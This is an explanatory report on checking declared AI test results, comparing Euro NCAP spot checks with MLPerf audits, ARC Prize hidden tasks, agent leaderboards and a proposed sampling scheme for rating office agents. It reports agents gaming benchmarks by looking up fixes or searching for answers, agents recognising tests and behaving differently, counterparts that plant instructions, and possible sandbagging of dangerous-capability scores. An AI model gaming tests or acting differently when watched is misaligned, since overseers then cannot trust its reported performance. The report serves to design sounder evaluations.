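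| Scenario | Swiss Re speeds (km/h) | Euro NCAP speeds then (km/h) |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary car ahead | 55–125 | 10–80 |
| Car ahead moving at 20 km/h | 55–125 | 30–80 |
| Pedestrian walking along the road | 45–85 | 20–60 |
| Child running out from behind an obstruction | 45–75 | 10–60 |
| Cyclist emerging from behind an obstruction | 45–85 | 10–60 |
| Loose tyre or pallet on the road, by day | 55–105 | Not tested |

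The cars differed widely, although Swiss Re had picked models with all the latest safety features that it expected to be among the safest. With scenarios weighted by European accident data, the best production car would be expected to prevent about 17 times as many collisions with other cars as two of its rivals, and one car would be expected to prevent none. Two cars scored zero for pedestrians, cyclists and similar road users. Even two models of the same make could differ by a factor of two.

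A car that was good at one task wasn't always good at another. The production car that did best in scenarios with other cars ranked fourth of twelve at protecting pedestrians and cyclists under European scenario weights, and tenth under American ones. Both rankings used the same track results, so the drop came entirely from how much each scenario counted.

The procedure exaggerates some of these gaps. The testers began at the lowest speed and stopped once a car didn't brake at all, and a car that didn't respond to a target by day automatically failed at night. A system that works perfectly up to 50 km/h and switches off above that would score zero against a stationary car in this study, but could earn many points in Euro NCAP's grid. Luminar, which makes lidar sensors, funded the study but had no part in its design or analysis. The prototype, which used only lidar, scored highest overall.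 Luminar's funding is a reason for caution about the prototype's lead, but less so about the differences between production cars.

The tests by Di Lillo and colleagues show that expensive, well-equipped cars can perform very differently at higher speeds. But the cars were kept anonymous, so readers can't compare the results with each car's Euro NCAP score or tell whether a good grid score is a poor guide to performance at those speeds. Finding out would require testing the same named cars at speeds inside and outside the grid. Euro NCAP's 2026 grid for a stationary car still ends at 80 km/h, so speeds from 85 to 125 km/h would be an obvious place to start.

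### Better ratings and fewer injuries

Accurate predictions don't guarantee a useful rating. A manufacturer could predict every headform result exactly in a test that has little to do with how pedestrians are hurt. A rating could also track real injuries well even if some manufacturers had inflated their scores a little.

*Comparison Between Euro NCAP Test Results and Real-World Crash Data* (Kullgren, Lie and Tingvall, 2010) examines injuries to car occupants in Swedish crashes. It compares the two cars in each collision, which removes much of the difference in crash severity. The risk of fatal injury was 68 per cent lower in five-star cars than in two-star cars (± 32 percentage points), and the risk of fatal or serious injury was 23 per cent lower (± 8 percentage points). Five-star cars also tend to be newer, so features that Euro NCAP doesn't test may explain part of the difference.

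*Correlation between Pedestrian Injury Severity in Real-Life Crashes and Euro NCAP Pedestrian Test Results* (Pastor, 2013) covers pedestrians hit by cars in Germany between 2009 and 2011. Pastor estimated that a pedestrian hit by a car that scored 22 points was 35 per cent less likely to die than one hit by a car that scored 5 points, and 16 per cent less likely to be seriously injured. This is good evidence that softer car fronts save lives, but it isn't evidence about manufacturers' predictions, because Euro NCAP rated those cars under its older procedure, which didn't use them.

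*Effects of Automatic Emergency Braking Systems on Pedestrian Crash Risk* (Cicchino, 2022) compared US cars with and without automatic braking that detects pedestrians. Equipped cars had about 27 per cent fewer pedestrian crashes and 30 per cent fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian. The study didn't compare cars with high and low scores, so it can't show whether a greener grid means fewer crashes. It also found no reduction on unlit roads at night, on roads with limits of 50 mph or more, or when the car was turning. At the time, IIHS ran its pedestrian tests in daylight, with the car driving straight ahead at no more than 60 km/h (37 mph).

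## How AI developers' reported results are checked today

Much of what the public knows about AI systems comes from test results that developers and hardware vendors report, and outsiders re-run only some of those tests. The arrangement most like Euro NCAP's is MLPerf, a set of speed benchmarks in which an auditor may pick a random sample of a vendor's results and run them again. For AI models and agents, outside organisations more often run their own tests than repeat the developer's. As of late 2026, no law or public pledge appears to require anyone to re-test a random sample of declared results.

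### Speed results that vendors measure themselves

MLPerf measures how fast computers train and run AI models. Vendors run the tests themselves, and MLCommons, the industry consortium that manages MLPerf, publishes their results after a review. MLCommons' *Congratulations to MLPerf Inference v6.0* lists 24 participants in the spring 2026 round, including Nvidia, AMD, Google and Intel.

A vendor submits its speeds to MLPerf with the logs, a description of the machine, and enough information about the software for someone else to reproduce the result. In the closed division, every vendor also has to run the same models, so none can look faster by choosing an easier one.

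Vendors choose which MLPerf benchmarks to enter. According to The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs*, AMD submitted nothing for DeepSeek-R1, a large language model where Nvidia's results were strongest. Unlike a Euro NCAP grid, MLPerf has no overall score, so a vendor loses no points by leaving out a benchmark.

MLPerf has compliance tests for three ways a vendor could make its machine look faster. The vendor could store the answers to repeated queries, so one test checks whether the machine becomes much faster when queries repeat. It could calculate less accurately when the benchmark measures only speed, so another test records a random selection of answers during the speed run and compares them with the answers from a separate accuracy run. It could also tune its software to the exact order of the queries, because vendors receive the official random seed, the number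 from which the benchmark generates that order, a week before the deadline. A third test therefore changes the seed.

Under MLCommons's instructions, vendors run these tests themselves and upload the logs. The tests can therefore expose software that breaks the rules, but not a vendor that falsifies its logs the way Daihatsu falsified test records. The number of tests also varies by benchmark. The 2024 rules required three for an older image-recognition model, one for the language model Llama 2 70B, and none for the image generator Stable Diffusion XL.

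### Competitors as reviewers

In the three weeks before the final results, vendors check each other's submissions. Under the 2024 rules, every submitter can read all the results and code, and must review at least one other submission. MLCommons ranks the submitters by how many results they sent and pairs neighbours in the ranking, so large vendors tend to review each other.

Chip makers have a strong motive to check rivals' results carefully because, unlike the plants' auditors in Gujarat, they gain by finding a fault. But the same companies also decide the outcome. When the review committee can't agree, each submitter has one vote, even on an objection to its own result. The consortium calls this a "balance of interests". Vendors' staff also help to run the benchmark. Miro Hodak of AMD co-chairs the working group for inference (running trained models), and Zhihan Jiang, who wrote the audit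 guidelines, is listed as an Nvidia employee in the consortium's 2026 acknowledgements.

A vendor whose result breaks the rules can correct it, withdraw it, or move it to the open division, where vendors may use different models. The committee may overlook a fault that changes performance by less than 2 per cent if the vendor promises to correct it next time. It can also vote, by a two-thirds majority, to exclude a deceptive submission. After publication, any consortium member can object, but the rules provide for this only if correcting the fault would lower performance by more than 5 per cent.

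These remedies take away an advantage the vendor shouldn't have had, but they don't include a fine. The vendor's reputation may not suffer much either, because the committee keeps its decisions confidential. Someone reading the published table can't tell whether a vendor withdrew an inflated result a week earlier.

The rules are stricter for machines that aren't on sale yet. A vendor may submit results for such a machine as a "preview", but must submit new results once customers can buy it, usually in the next round. If the new results aren't at least as good, allowing for noise, MLCommons marks the preview as invalid. Euro NCAP could do the same for cars it tests before launch by repeating some tests on a car from a dealer.

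### What an MLPerf auditor repeats

An MLPerf audit resembles a set of verification tests. Under *MLPerf-Inference Audit Guidelines* (Jiang, 2022), the auditor signs a confidentiality agreement, then connects to the vendor's machine remotely or gives instructions while the vendor shares its screen. The auditor first checks that the processors, memory and software match the vendor's description and that customers can buy the system. Euro NCAP requires a series-production car for the same reason, though in an MLPerf audit the vendor still supplies the machine.

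The auditor then repeats some of the results, which takes from four hours to several days. Jiang lets the auditor choose any or all of the benchmarks or draw them at random, so an auditor who suspects a particular figure can check it directly. By convention, a repeated result counts as materially different if it differs from the original by more than 2 per cent.

Some checks change the task slightly, much as a robustness layer does in vehicle safety ratings. The auditor may ask the vendor to remove a layer from the AI model, which should make its answers inaccurate but leave its speed about the same. If the answers stay accurate, the software is probably replaying stored ones. The vendor must also give evidence that its software would speed up other models, for example by running a language model with a different vocabulary size.

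Jiang's guidelines cover what happens after a submission is selected for audit, but not how MLPerf selects it. Deterrence depends heavily on that selection. If MLPerf audited one submission in ten and the auditor repeated a quarter of the results in each audited submission, a given false figure would have a 1 in 40 chance of being checked. The MLPerf rules have no equivalent of the headform correction factor, so a vendor that inflates one figure mostly risks losing only that figure.

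The 2 per cent margin suits the inference benchmarks better than the training ones. MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* says that training results, even after averaging several runs, vary by roughly 2.5 per cent either way for image benchmarks and 5 per cent for the rest. An auditor who applied a 2 per cent limit to training results would reject many honest ones.

It is hard to tell how often audits find problems. MLCommons says it sometimes modifies or invalidates published results "for various reasons" and links to a log of the changes, but it doesn't attribute any of them to an audit in that statement. The log also wouldn't include corrections a vendor made before publication.

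Vendors may also advertise results that nobody has reviewed, but MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* require them to say so. The Decoder reports that in 2026 AMD quoted post-deadline results that reached 108 per cent of the performance of Nvidia's B200 chip, and noted that MLCommons hadn't verified them. AMD's *Reproducing the AMD MLPerf Inference v6.0 Submission Result* (Arunachalam, Hodak and colleagues, 2026) gives step-by-step instructions for repeating the company's official submission on other vendors' systems. A customer with the right hardware can follow them without waiting for an audit.

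### ARC Prize's hidden tasks

ARC Prize, a non-profit foundation, tests AI models on the ARC-AGI benchmarks, which consist of puzzles and, in the latest version, simple games. It runs the tests itself on tasks that it keeps hidden. Developers can announce their own scores on the public tasks, but ARC Prize counts a score as verified only if it comes from the hidden tasks, so a developer can't improve its place in the verified ranking by inflating its own figure.

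The foundation tests on the whole hidden set rather than checking a sample of declared results. It can afford this because a run costs far less than a series of crash tests. It caps the cost at $10,000 per run and bases each score on a single run.

The hidden tasks are hard to keep secret. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes two hidden sets of 120 tasks each for ARC-AGI-2, the second version of the benchmark. The foundation keeps one set fully private and uses the other, which it calls semi-private, to compare systems on its leaderboard. To test a commercial model, it has to send the semi-private tasks to an outside company's servers. It requires the company not to retain them, and it releases a new version of the benchmark about once a year in case some have leaked. Euro NCAP, by contrast, can publish its whole headform grid because it only has to keep secret which points will be drawn for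 testing.

The foundation decides which models to test. It tests a commercial model only if the provider's revenue is more than $10 million a month, on the theory that paying customers push such companies to build models that work well outside benchmarks. It accepts donations from AI developers, but it discloses them and doesn't let the developers delay a result.

Testing a system on both public and hidden tasks can show whether its makers have fitted it to the public ones. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* gives both scores for five systems from 2024 or earlier on ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the benchmark. The last column of this table shows the hidden score divided by the public one, a ratio like Euro NCAP's correction factor.

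| System | Public tasks | Hidden tasks | Hidden / public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ryan Greenblatt's system | 42% | 43% | 1.02 |
| Icecuber, a 2020 competition winner | 39% | 17% | 0.44 |
| Claude 3.5 | 21% | 14% | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o | 9% | 5% | 0.56 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 8% | 4.5% | 0.56 |

Icecuber's score fell by more than half from the public tasks in ARC-AGI-1 to the hidden ones. The public tasks are easier, but that probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because Greenblatt's system did equally well on both.

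The foundation now uses such comparisons to decide whether to accept open-source systems that outsiders submit. The public and hidden scores must be within 10 percentage points on ARC-AGI-1, 3 points on ARC-AGI-2 and 15 points on ARC-AGI-3. Only Icecuber, of the five systems in the table, would fail the 10-point test, but all except Greenblatt's would fail under Euro NCAP's acceptance window of 0.85 to 1.15. A limit in percentage points is more lenient for low-scoring systems. GPT-4o's score, for example, could fall by almost half and the difference would be only 4 points.

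The 3-point limit may be too strict for stronger systems. Suppose a system can solve half of all tasks of this kind, and its successes are independent. On 120 hidden tasks, it will score within 3 points of 50 per cent only about half the time. An honest submission could easily fail because of which tasks were in the set.

The foundation reviews the code of each of these submissions before running it. It then replaces the public tasks with the hidden ones and runs the program without the author's help. If it concludes that someone has targeted the hidden tasks or manipulated a result, it can remove the score, announce the removal, and permanently bar the offender.

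### Two correct scores for GPT-6 Astra

A model's score also depends on its harness, the software that passes it the task and carries out the actions it chooses. For ARC-AGI-3, in which the model plays unfamiliar games, ARC Prize may report results from two harnesses. The Standard harness is minimal, works the same way for every developer, and lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own features for long sessions, such as preserving the model's reasoning between requests and condensing a long history.

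In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent on the Provider Adapter harness. Both figures are correct. If OpenAI had declared 99.9 per cent and a checker had repeated the test on the Standard harness, the correction factor would have been 0.63, far below Euro NCAP's limit of 0.85, and it would have looked as if OpenAI had greatly overstated its score. If OpenAI had declared 62.7 per cent and the checker had used the Provider Adapter harness, the factor would have been 1.59.

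The Standard figure is better for comparing models from different developers, because none of those developers designed the interface. The Provider Adapter figure is a better guide to what a customer could achieve with OpenAI's own tools. A spot check can't determine which figure to publish, so the developer and the checker have to agree on the harness before the developer declares a result.

They also have to agree on other settings. For each model, the foundation publishes a configuration that specifies the amount of reasoning and the limits on text length. It gives the model no extra tools, such as code execution, unless the configuration lists them, and it bans web search because it could leak the hidden tasks. For ARC-AGI-3, it also publishes a replay of each game so anyone can see how the model reached its score.

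### Run logs on agent leaderboards

Many leaderboards for AI agents don't have the resources to run every entry. ARC Prize gives submissions to its community leaderboard only a light review and verifies a few exceptional ones. Other organisers ask submitters for run logs, which record what the agent did at each step.

Logs can reveal cheating that a repeat run would miss. On SWE-bench, agents try to fix real bugs in open-source software, and submitters send logs along with the fixes. In 2025, researchers found that some agents had looked up the official fix in the project's later history, which the test environment had left accessible. Repeating those runs in the same environment could have produced the same score, because the agent could have looked up the fix again. The organisers had to change the test to close the loophole.

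Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard runs the agents itself and uses a language model to help read the logs. It found agents that searched online for the benchmark instead of solving the task. This can happen without any dishonesty by the developer, who may not know that the agent found a shortcut. Car makers have no close equivalent, because the parts being tested can't search for answers.

Some leaderboards reduce the effect of luck by requiring repeated attempts. Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line tasks, requires at least five attempts at each task. If an agent had an even chance of solving each of 120 tasks, its score would typically vary by about 4.6 percentage points from run to run. A developer that ran the whole benchmark five times and reported only the best run would gain about 5 points on average. Averaging all five runs removes that gain and cuts the typical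 error to about 2 points. But the developer could still run several batches of five and submit only the best batch, with genuine logs.

### Outside evaluation by METR and the UK institute

METR, a non-profit research organisation, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, test advanced models for dangerous capabilities, sometimes before release. METR is best known for estimating the length of tasks that an agent can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would take. The UK institute tests, among other things, whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon.

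Both normally choose the tasks, run the model and report what they find, rather than starting from a list of results the developer has declared. This is closer to the early Euro NCAP tests, in which the assessor looked for a car's worst spots. They can find something the developer never thought to measure, but their results don't show what share of the developer's own figures is accurate, because they don't sample those figures. They also depend largely on developers for access before release, whereas Euro NCAP can buy a car from a dealer.

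METR sometimes reviews a developer's evidence instead of running a full set of tests. In 2025, it reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on the risk that its models could sabotage people's work. Such a review can find a gap in the argument or a badly designed experiment, but it isn't a random re-test.

Unlike a car maker, a developer that reports on dangerous capabilities may prefer a low score, because a high one could delay a release or require costly safeguards. It could get a low score without making up results, by using a harness that doesn't suit the model. The two scores for GPT-6 Astra show how much difference a harness can make. A checker that repeated a low score with the developer's setup would confirm it but learn little about what the model can do in a better setup.

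### Laws and pledges in late 2026

The European Commission has the strongest formal powers. Since August 2026, it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models. It may evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the developer's information isn't enough to judge compliance or to investigate serious risks. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are more like the EPA's over Hyundai and Kia than Euro NCAP's over a manufacturer that overclaims. But the Commission decides when to use them, and the Act doesn't require it to check a random sample of a developer's results.

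Audits under an Illinois law, SB 315, are due to begin in 2028. An auditor can check whether a company follows its own safety procedures without repeating any tests, and the law doesn't appear to require random re-testing.

Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in September 2026 to accept embedded evaluators, outside specialists who work inside the company. These evaluators might see failed runs, unpublished results and changes to the harness, which an auditor could not find in a finished report. They would be well placed to pick declared results at random and repeat them, but neither company appears to have promised that they will. The pledges are voluntary, so a company could end the arrangement after an unwelcome finding.

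## Designing random spot checks for AI agents

Several people and organisations have proposed car-style safety ratings for AI, but none appears to have suggested that developers declare results for a whole grid of tests and the rating body then re-test a random sample. Such a scheme is feasible, but declared results would save fewer tests than they do on a car bonnet, and for many software tasks it would be simpler to run every test.

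### Proposals for car-style ratings

Axios' *Independent validation will help AVs meet higher safety standards* (2018) called for extending NHTSA's five-star approach to the software of self-driving cars. It noted that the difficulty of designing such a test and the fear of stifling innovation had discouraged people. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Automatic Testing Mechanism (ATM)* project in York demonstrated a way to compute an NCAP-like rating for robots automatically.

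Frazier (2023), in *The Case for Prioritizing the Creation of an AI Benchmarking Consortium*, proposed a testing body for AI modelled on IIHS. AI developers hold most of the information that regulators need, and IIHS has shown that a private body can push firms to improve their products by testing them and publishing the results. IIHS also keeps changing its tests as manufacturers learn to pass them. Frazier admits that the comparison has limits, because a car crash is immediate and visible, while harm from AI may take years to develop and puzzle even experts. The new body would also have to compete with AI companies for staff and find funding without conditions, as IIHS does from insurers.

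In May 2026, the US non-profit Common Sense Media, which reviews films and apps for parents, launched a Youth AI Safety Institute with an approach modelled on crash-test ratings. The institute has an annual budget of $20 million and plans to rate AI products, according to *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute* (Hendrix, 2026).

*Margrethe Vestager backs new AI Safety Institute for children* (Hajdari, 2026) pointed out that the institute hadn't yet explained what a crash test for a chatbot would involve. AI products change continuously and behave differently in different contexts, so they are hard to test under standard conditions. The US broadcaster KRDO also expected ratings to be much harder to produce for AI than for cars, because AI tools have so many uses. *Making AI Safety Evaluations Smarter* (Common Sense Media) reports that the institute has since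 begun working with Harvard researchers to find out which evaluation methods are reliable. Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation are among the institute's funders, although it says it has full editorial independence.

The institute already plans to publish evaluations that developers can run on their own models, and to test products itself. If it required developers to submit their results first, it could check a random sample of them.

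### A grid for an office agent

Suppose a rating body wants to rate agents that answer email, book travel and pay invoices. Each cell of its grid combines one of 50 kinds of task, one of four sets of tools, a level of permission and a type of counterpart, meaning another agent that the rated agent has to deal with. The rated agent either acts alone or asks a person to approve each step. It has no counterpart, a cooperative one, a careless one, one that bargains hard, or one that hides instructions in its messages to trick the rated agent. That makes 50 × 4 × 2 × 5 = 2,000 cells.

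The rating body publishes the grid and some sample tasks but keeps the test tasks secret. A developer that knew all 2,000 tasks could train its agent on the answers without making it better at similar work.

Next, the developer freezes the agent, including the model, its instructions and tools, and the harness that connects it to the task. The harness has to be included because GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how much it matters. The developer can deposit a cryptographic hash of the files, a short code that will no longer match if anyone alters them. A hash is little help if the model runs only on the developer's servers, so in that case the rating body should buy access through an ordinary customer account, much as Euro NCAP buys cars from dealers.

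For each cell, the developer declares how often the agent completes the task and how often it does something harmful, such as paying the wrong person or deleting files it was told to keep. The rating body needs both figures because an agent that refuses every request does no harm but also completes no tasks.

The rating body draws the cells only after that. It could base the draw on numbers from a public lottery held after the deadline, using a formula it published beforehand. The developer could then confirm that the draw was random, which manufacturers can't do under Euro NCAP's rules.

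### 81 successes in 100 runs

Suppose the developer claims an average success rate of 90 per cent. The rating body draws 100 of the 2,000 cells, whose declared average is also 90 per cent, and runs the agent once in each. The agent succeeds 81 times.

correction factor = 81 / 90 = 0.90

corrected score = 0.90 × 90% = 81%

The standard error is √(0.81 × 0.19 / 100), or about 4 percentage points, so the true success rate is probably between 73 and 89 per cent. If the claim of 90 per cent were accurate, the agent would succeed 81 times or fewer in only about one in 200 draws.

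Euro NCAP would accept this prediction under its window of 0.85 to 1.15. A rating body for agents could use a narrower window, because when a claim of 90 per cent is accurate, the factor from 100 runs varies by only about 0.03 from draw to draw.

To discourage overclaiming, the rating body could deduct one and a half times the shortfall when the shortfall exceeds two standard errors (6 points for a claim of 90 per cent). This developer fell short by 9 points, so it would lose 13.5 and score 76.5 per cent. An accurate claim would incur the extra deduction in only about one draw in 50. A claim inflated by 2 or 3 points would usually avoid the extra deduction but would still be corrected.

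With a budget of 100 runs, testing many cells once each is usually better than testing a few repeatedly. Suppose the agent's true success rate is 95 per cent in 1,200 of the cells and 60 per cent in the other 800, which averages 81 per cent. Running 100 cells once each would give a standard error of 3.9 points, compared with 5.2 points for running 20 cells five times each.

But running a cell once can't test the claim for that cell, since an agent that succeeds 95 per cent of the time still fails once in 20 runs. It also doesn't show how consistent the agent is. Customers can plan around an agent that always succeeds at the same half of their tasks, but not around one that has a 50 per cent chance at each. The rating body could run all 100 cells once, then pick ten at random and run each of those another ten times.

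### Rare harmful actions

A correction factor doesn't work for harmful actions, because developers will usually declare a rate close to zero and the factor divides by it. Small samples also miss rare events. An agent that does something harmful in 1 per cent of runs has a 37 per cent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of doing nothing harmful in 100 runs.

If 100 runs show no harm, the rating body can say with 95 per cent confidence that harm occurs in less than 3 per cent of runs. It would need about 3,000 harmless runs to support a claim of less than 0.1 per cent. One harmful run is much more informative, because if the developer declared one harmful action in 10,000 runs and the claim were true, 100 runs would have only a 1 per cent chance of showing any harm.

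The rating body can find more harm with the same number of runs if it concentrates on the riskiest cells. In 200 of the office grid's 2,000 cells, the agent acts alone and faces a counterpart that tries to trick it. If all the harm occurs in those cells, an overall rate of 1 per cent means a rate of 10 per cent there, and the chance of seeing no harm in 30 runs is only 4 per cent. The rating body would have to report the rate for those cells separately, or give those runs less weight in the overall figure.

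### Prediction-powered inference

Machine-learning researchers use a method called prediction-powered inference (PPI) to combine many cheap predictions with a few trusted measurements. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, gives this formula for an average:

estimate = average prediction over all cells + average of (result − prediction) over the tested cells

In the office example, this gives 90 + (81 − 90) = 81 per cent. PPI adds a correction, whereas Euro NCAP multiplies by a correction factor, but the results are often close. For Euro NCAP's worked headform example, PPI would give a corrected total of 172.0 for the ordinary points, compared with 172.8 under the official method. Mozer shows that survey statisticians were already using the PPI formula in the 1970s and called it the difference estimator.

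The estimate is right on average however bad the predictions are, provided that the tested cells are a random sample and nobody changes the predictions after the draw. Good predictions make the estimate more precise. Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, give the variance (the square of the standard error) for a version that adjusts how heavily the estimate relies on the predictions:

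variance = (1 − *n*/*N*) × *S*²/*n* × (1 − *ρ*²)

Here *n* is the number of tested cells, *N* is the number of cells in the grid, *S*² is the variance of the results, and *ρ* is the correlation between predictions and results. On a large grid, using the predictions reduces the number of runs needed by a fraction of about *ρ*². A correlation of 0.4 reduces it by 16 per cent, 0.7 by about half, and 0.9 by about four fifths.

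If the developer declares 90 per cent for every cell, the predictions don't reduce the number of runs needed, because they don't distinguish easy cells from hard ones. Suppose it declares 100 per cent for the 1,200 easier cells and 75 per cent for the 800 harder ones, which still averages 90. The standard error then falls from 3.9 to 3.6 points, the same precision as about 120 runs would give without predictions. Even if it declared the exact success rate for each cell, the standard error would be 3.5 points, because luck still affects each run. In Euro NCAP's headform example, by contrast, ten strikes with predictions gave the same precision as about 70 without.

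Tests of robots have produced savings of a similar size. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) describes simulating a robot's performance in many situations and running physical trials in a random sample of them. This reduced the number of physical trials needed for similar precision by 20 to 25 per cent. The paper also describes a case in which the simulator was too unrealistic to reduce the number of trials. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) combines simulated and physical trials in the same way for robots that handle objects.

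Emmenegger and colleagues used PPI to measure how much language models changed their answers to election questions when told about the user's background or politics. An AI model scored the differences between answers, and people scored a smaller sample. Corrections learned from other, similar comparisons made the estimates more precise when few human scores were available. But the researchers also prove that, in large samples, such a correction adds nothing to the standard adjustment if it only shifts or rescales the AI scores.

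A single correction can distort separate scores for parts of the grid. Suppose the declared success rates are accurate where a person approves each step but 18 points too high where the agent acts alone. If the rating body applies the average correction of 9 points to both, the first score will be 9 points too low and the second will still be 9 points too high. Mozer describes the same problem in experiments that compare two groups, and more tests don't solve it. Each separately published score needs its own sample and correction.

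*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that most PPI methods for AI evaluation also assume that earlier results don't influence which tests come next. If a rating body does extra runs after a suspicious failure, it should leave those runs out of the correction or use one of the newer methods that allow earlier results to guide testing.

### How well anyone can predict an agent's results

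*Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (Krsteski and Meyer, 2026) tested whether a task's difficulty could be predicted before any agent attempted it. The researchers estimated the difficulty of 5,230 tasks from 17 agent benchmarks based on which agents had solved each one, then tried to predict those estimates from the tasks' descriptions and related features. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.40 with the estimates when the researchers could learn from other tasks in the same benchmark, but only 0.23 on a benchmark that was new to the predictor. If declared success rates matched results no better than that, they would save a rating body about 16 per cent of its runs at a correlation of 0.40 and 5 per cent at 0.23.

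An accuracy score can also overstate how good a predictor is. Krsteski and Meyer tested a predictor that treated every task as equally difficult. It still scored 0.715 on a common measure of accuracy, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, because some agents are better than others at almost everything. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) warns that programs meant to detect when a run is going wrong can similarly score well by identifying hard tasks, without detecting anything about the run itself. A rating body should therefore check whether a developer's predictions distinguish between cells, as well as whether the average is right.

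Predictions improve with more information about the task. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026) explained 41 per cent of the variation in success rates on software repairs, partly by using the official solution to each problem. Only the rating body has the solutions to its secret tasks. *Agent psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and Fried, 2026) uses features of the task, the underlying model and the harness to predict how likely an agent is to succeed at a coding task it hasn't tried. With such methods, a rating body could make its own predictions, which it would have no motive to inflate, and use them in PPI instead of the developer's.

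The developer can run its own agent beforehand. In the software-repair study, only 17.7 per cent of tasks had mixed outcomes when agents repeated them. A developer that knew the exact tasks could therefore predict most results with near certainty, and a small sample would be enough to check them. But it could also tune the agent to those tasks. Keeping the tasks secret would prevent this, but predictions would be less accurate and more test runs would be needed. For an AI rating, secrecy is probably worth the extra runs.

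Agents may become easier to predict. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) found that more capable models chose more consistently across settings, so the researchers needed less information about each setting to predict the models' choices. But the paper studied individual decisions, and an agent on a long task has many more chances to go wrong.

### Similar tasks and frequent updates

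An agent may book a flight to Paris, France, without trouble and fail with Paris, Texas. The corrected average is still valid despite such differences between similar tasks, because it depends on the random draw and doesn't assume that neighbouring cells behave alike.

The problem is greater for a customer who cares about one particular task, because they can learn little about it from an average of 81 per cent, and greater still if that task isn't in the grid. The weaker predictions on unfamiliar benchmarks suggest that results from one set of tasks don't reliably predict results on another.

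Updates are a more serious difficulty, because a developer can change an agent several times in a month, whereas a car's rating lasts at least six years. Euro NCAP's *Vision 2030* already warns that AI and over-the-air software updates challenge "the concept of a valid rating". An agent's rating should apply only to the frozen version and lapse when the developer replaces it, unless the new version passes a fresh check.

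That check needs many runs. If the rating body tests the old version in 100 cells and the new one in another 100, the standard error of the difference is about 5.5 points, so a drop of 10 points could still be chance. Running both versions in the same newly drawn cells would make the comparison more precise, because a hard cell would lower both scores. The developer would have to keep the old version available for this.

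### Agents that can tell a test from real use

A random draw won't catch an agent that recognises tests, just as repeated laboratory tests didn't catch Volkswagen's software. The agent might behave better during a test, or worse if it recognises that its mistakes won't harm anyone.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 AI models to identify the tests among records of chats and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They measured how often a model rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real session. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and the models scored between 76 and 89 per cent. The newest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each scored higher than the same company's older models.

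These figures are probably an upper limit, because the researchers asked the question directly. A model that can spot a test when asked may not notice one during a task, or may notice and behave no differently. Other methods give lower figures. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites measurements of a model's internal activity that showed signs of test recognition on about 26 per cent of problems in a software-repair benchmark, compared with under 1 per cent of real conversations. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models very rarely wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested, but it treats this as a lower limit, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

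Li and colleagues recommend reporting how recognisable a test is alongside its results. A rating body could do this for each drawn cell and compare the harm rates. If the agent did less harm in the most recognisable tests than in similar but more realistic ones, the declared figure would probably understate the harm rate in real use.

With customers' permission, the rating body could also draw random sessions of real work from the agent's logs and have people judge whether the agent succeeded and whether it did any harm. But such logs contain few of the rare, dangerous situations that a test can stage, so the rating body would need both staged tests and log reviews.

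### Counterparts that adapt

Other agents might change their behaviour after seeing how the rated agent acts, unlike the pedestrian-shaped soft targets used to test car braking. Suppose the rated agent usually accepts the third offer in a negotiation. Agents that deal with it often could learn to make two bad offers first. The rated agent would then get worse deals than in the test, although nobody had changed it and its declared results had been accurate.

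There seems to be little published evidence on how quickly such results go out of date. In each rating period, a rating body could replace the counterparts with the agents that customers' agents meet most often. It could also train one counterpart for a fixed number of practice rounds to exploit the frozen agent, and report that result separately. The rating should include the counterparts' names and the date, just as a car rating includes the test year.

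Sampling works well even when there are many combinations. If the office agent faced three counterparts at a time, chosen from ten types with repeats allowed, there would be 220 possible groups and the grid would have 88,000 cells. A sample of 100 cells would estimate the average across that grid almost as precisely as it would across a grid of 2,000.

The rating body would still have to decide how much weight to give each group, because some will be much more common than others. The choice of weights can change the ranking even if the results stay the same, as it did in Swiss Re's braking tests.

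### Why not run every test?

Copying software costs almost nothing, and a failed run doesn't damage it the way an impact test damages a bonnet. *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (2025) reports an average of $0.72 and about 15 minutes for one attempt at a computer task with GPT-5. At that price, one run in each of the 2,000 office cells would cost $1,440, compared with $72 for a sample of 100. The researchers completed 3,610 runs in about 16 hours on four machines. At that rate, the whole grid would take less than a day.

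For a grid like this, the rating body should run everything. The standard error would be under 1 point, and the developer couldn't raise its score by overclaiming. The rating body would also be much more likely to see rare harm, although 2,000 runs would still have about a 14 per cent chance of missing a harmful action that occurs once in 1,000 runs.

Other evaluations cost more:

- *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of testing one agent on eight benchmarks at about $800, mostly with a single attempt at each task. The 242 agent runs it studied cost about $46,000 in total.
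- *EarlyEval* (2026) reports over $2,200 for testing the most expensive of three models once on a single benchmark of software problems with images.

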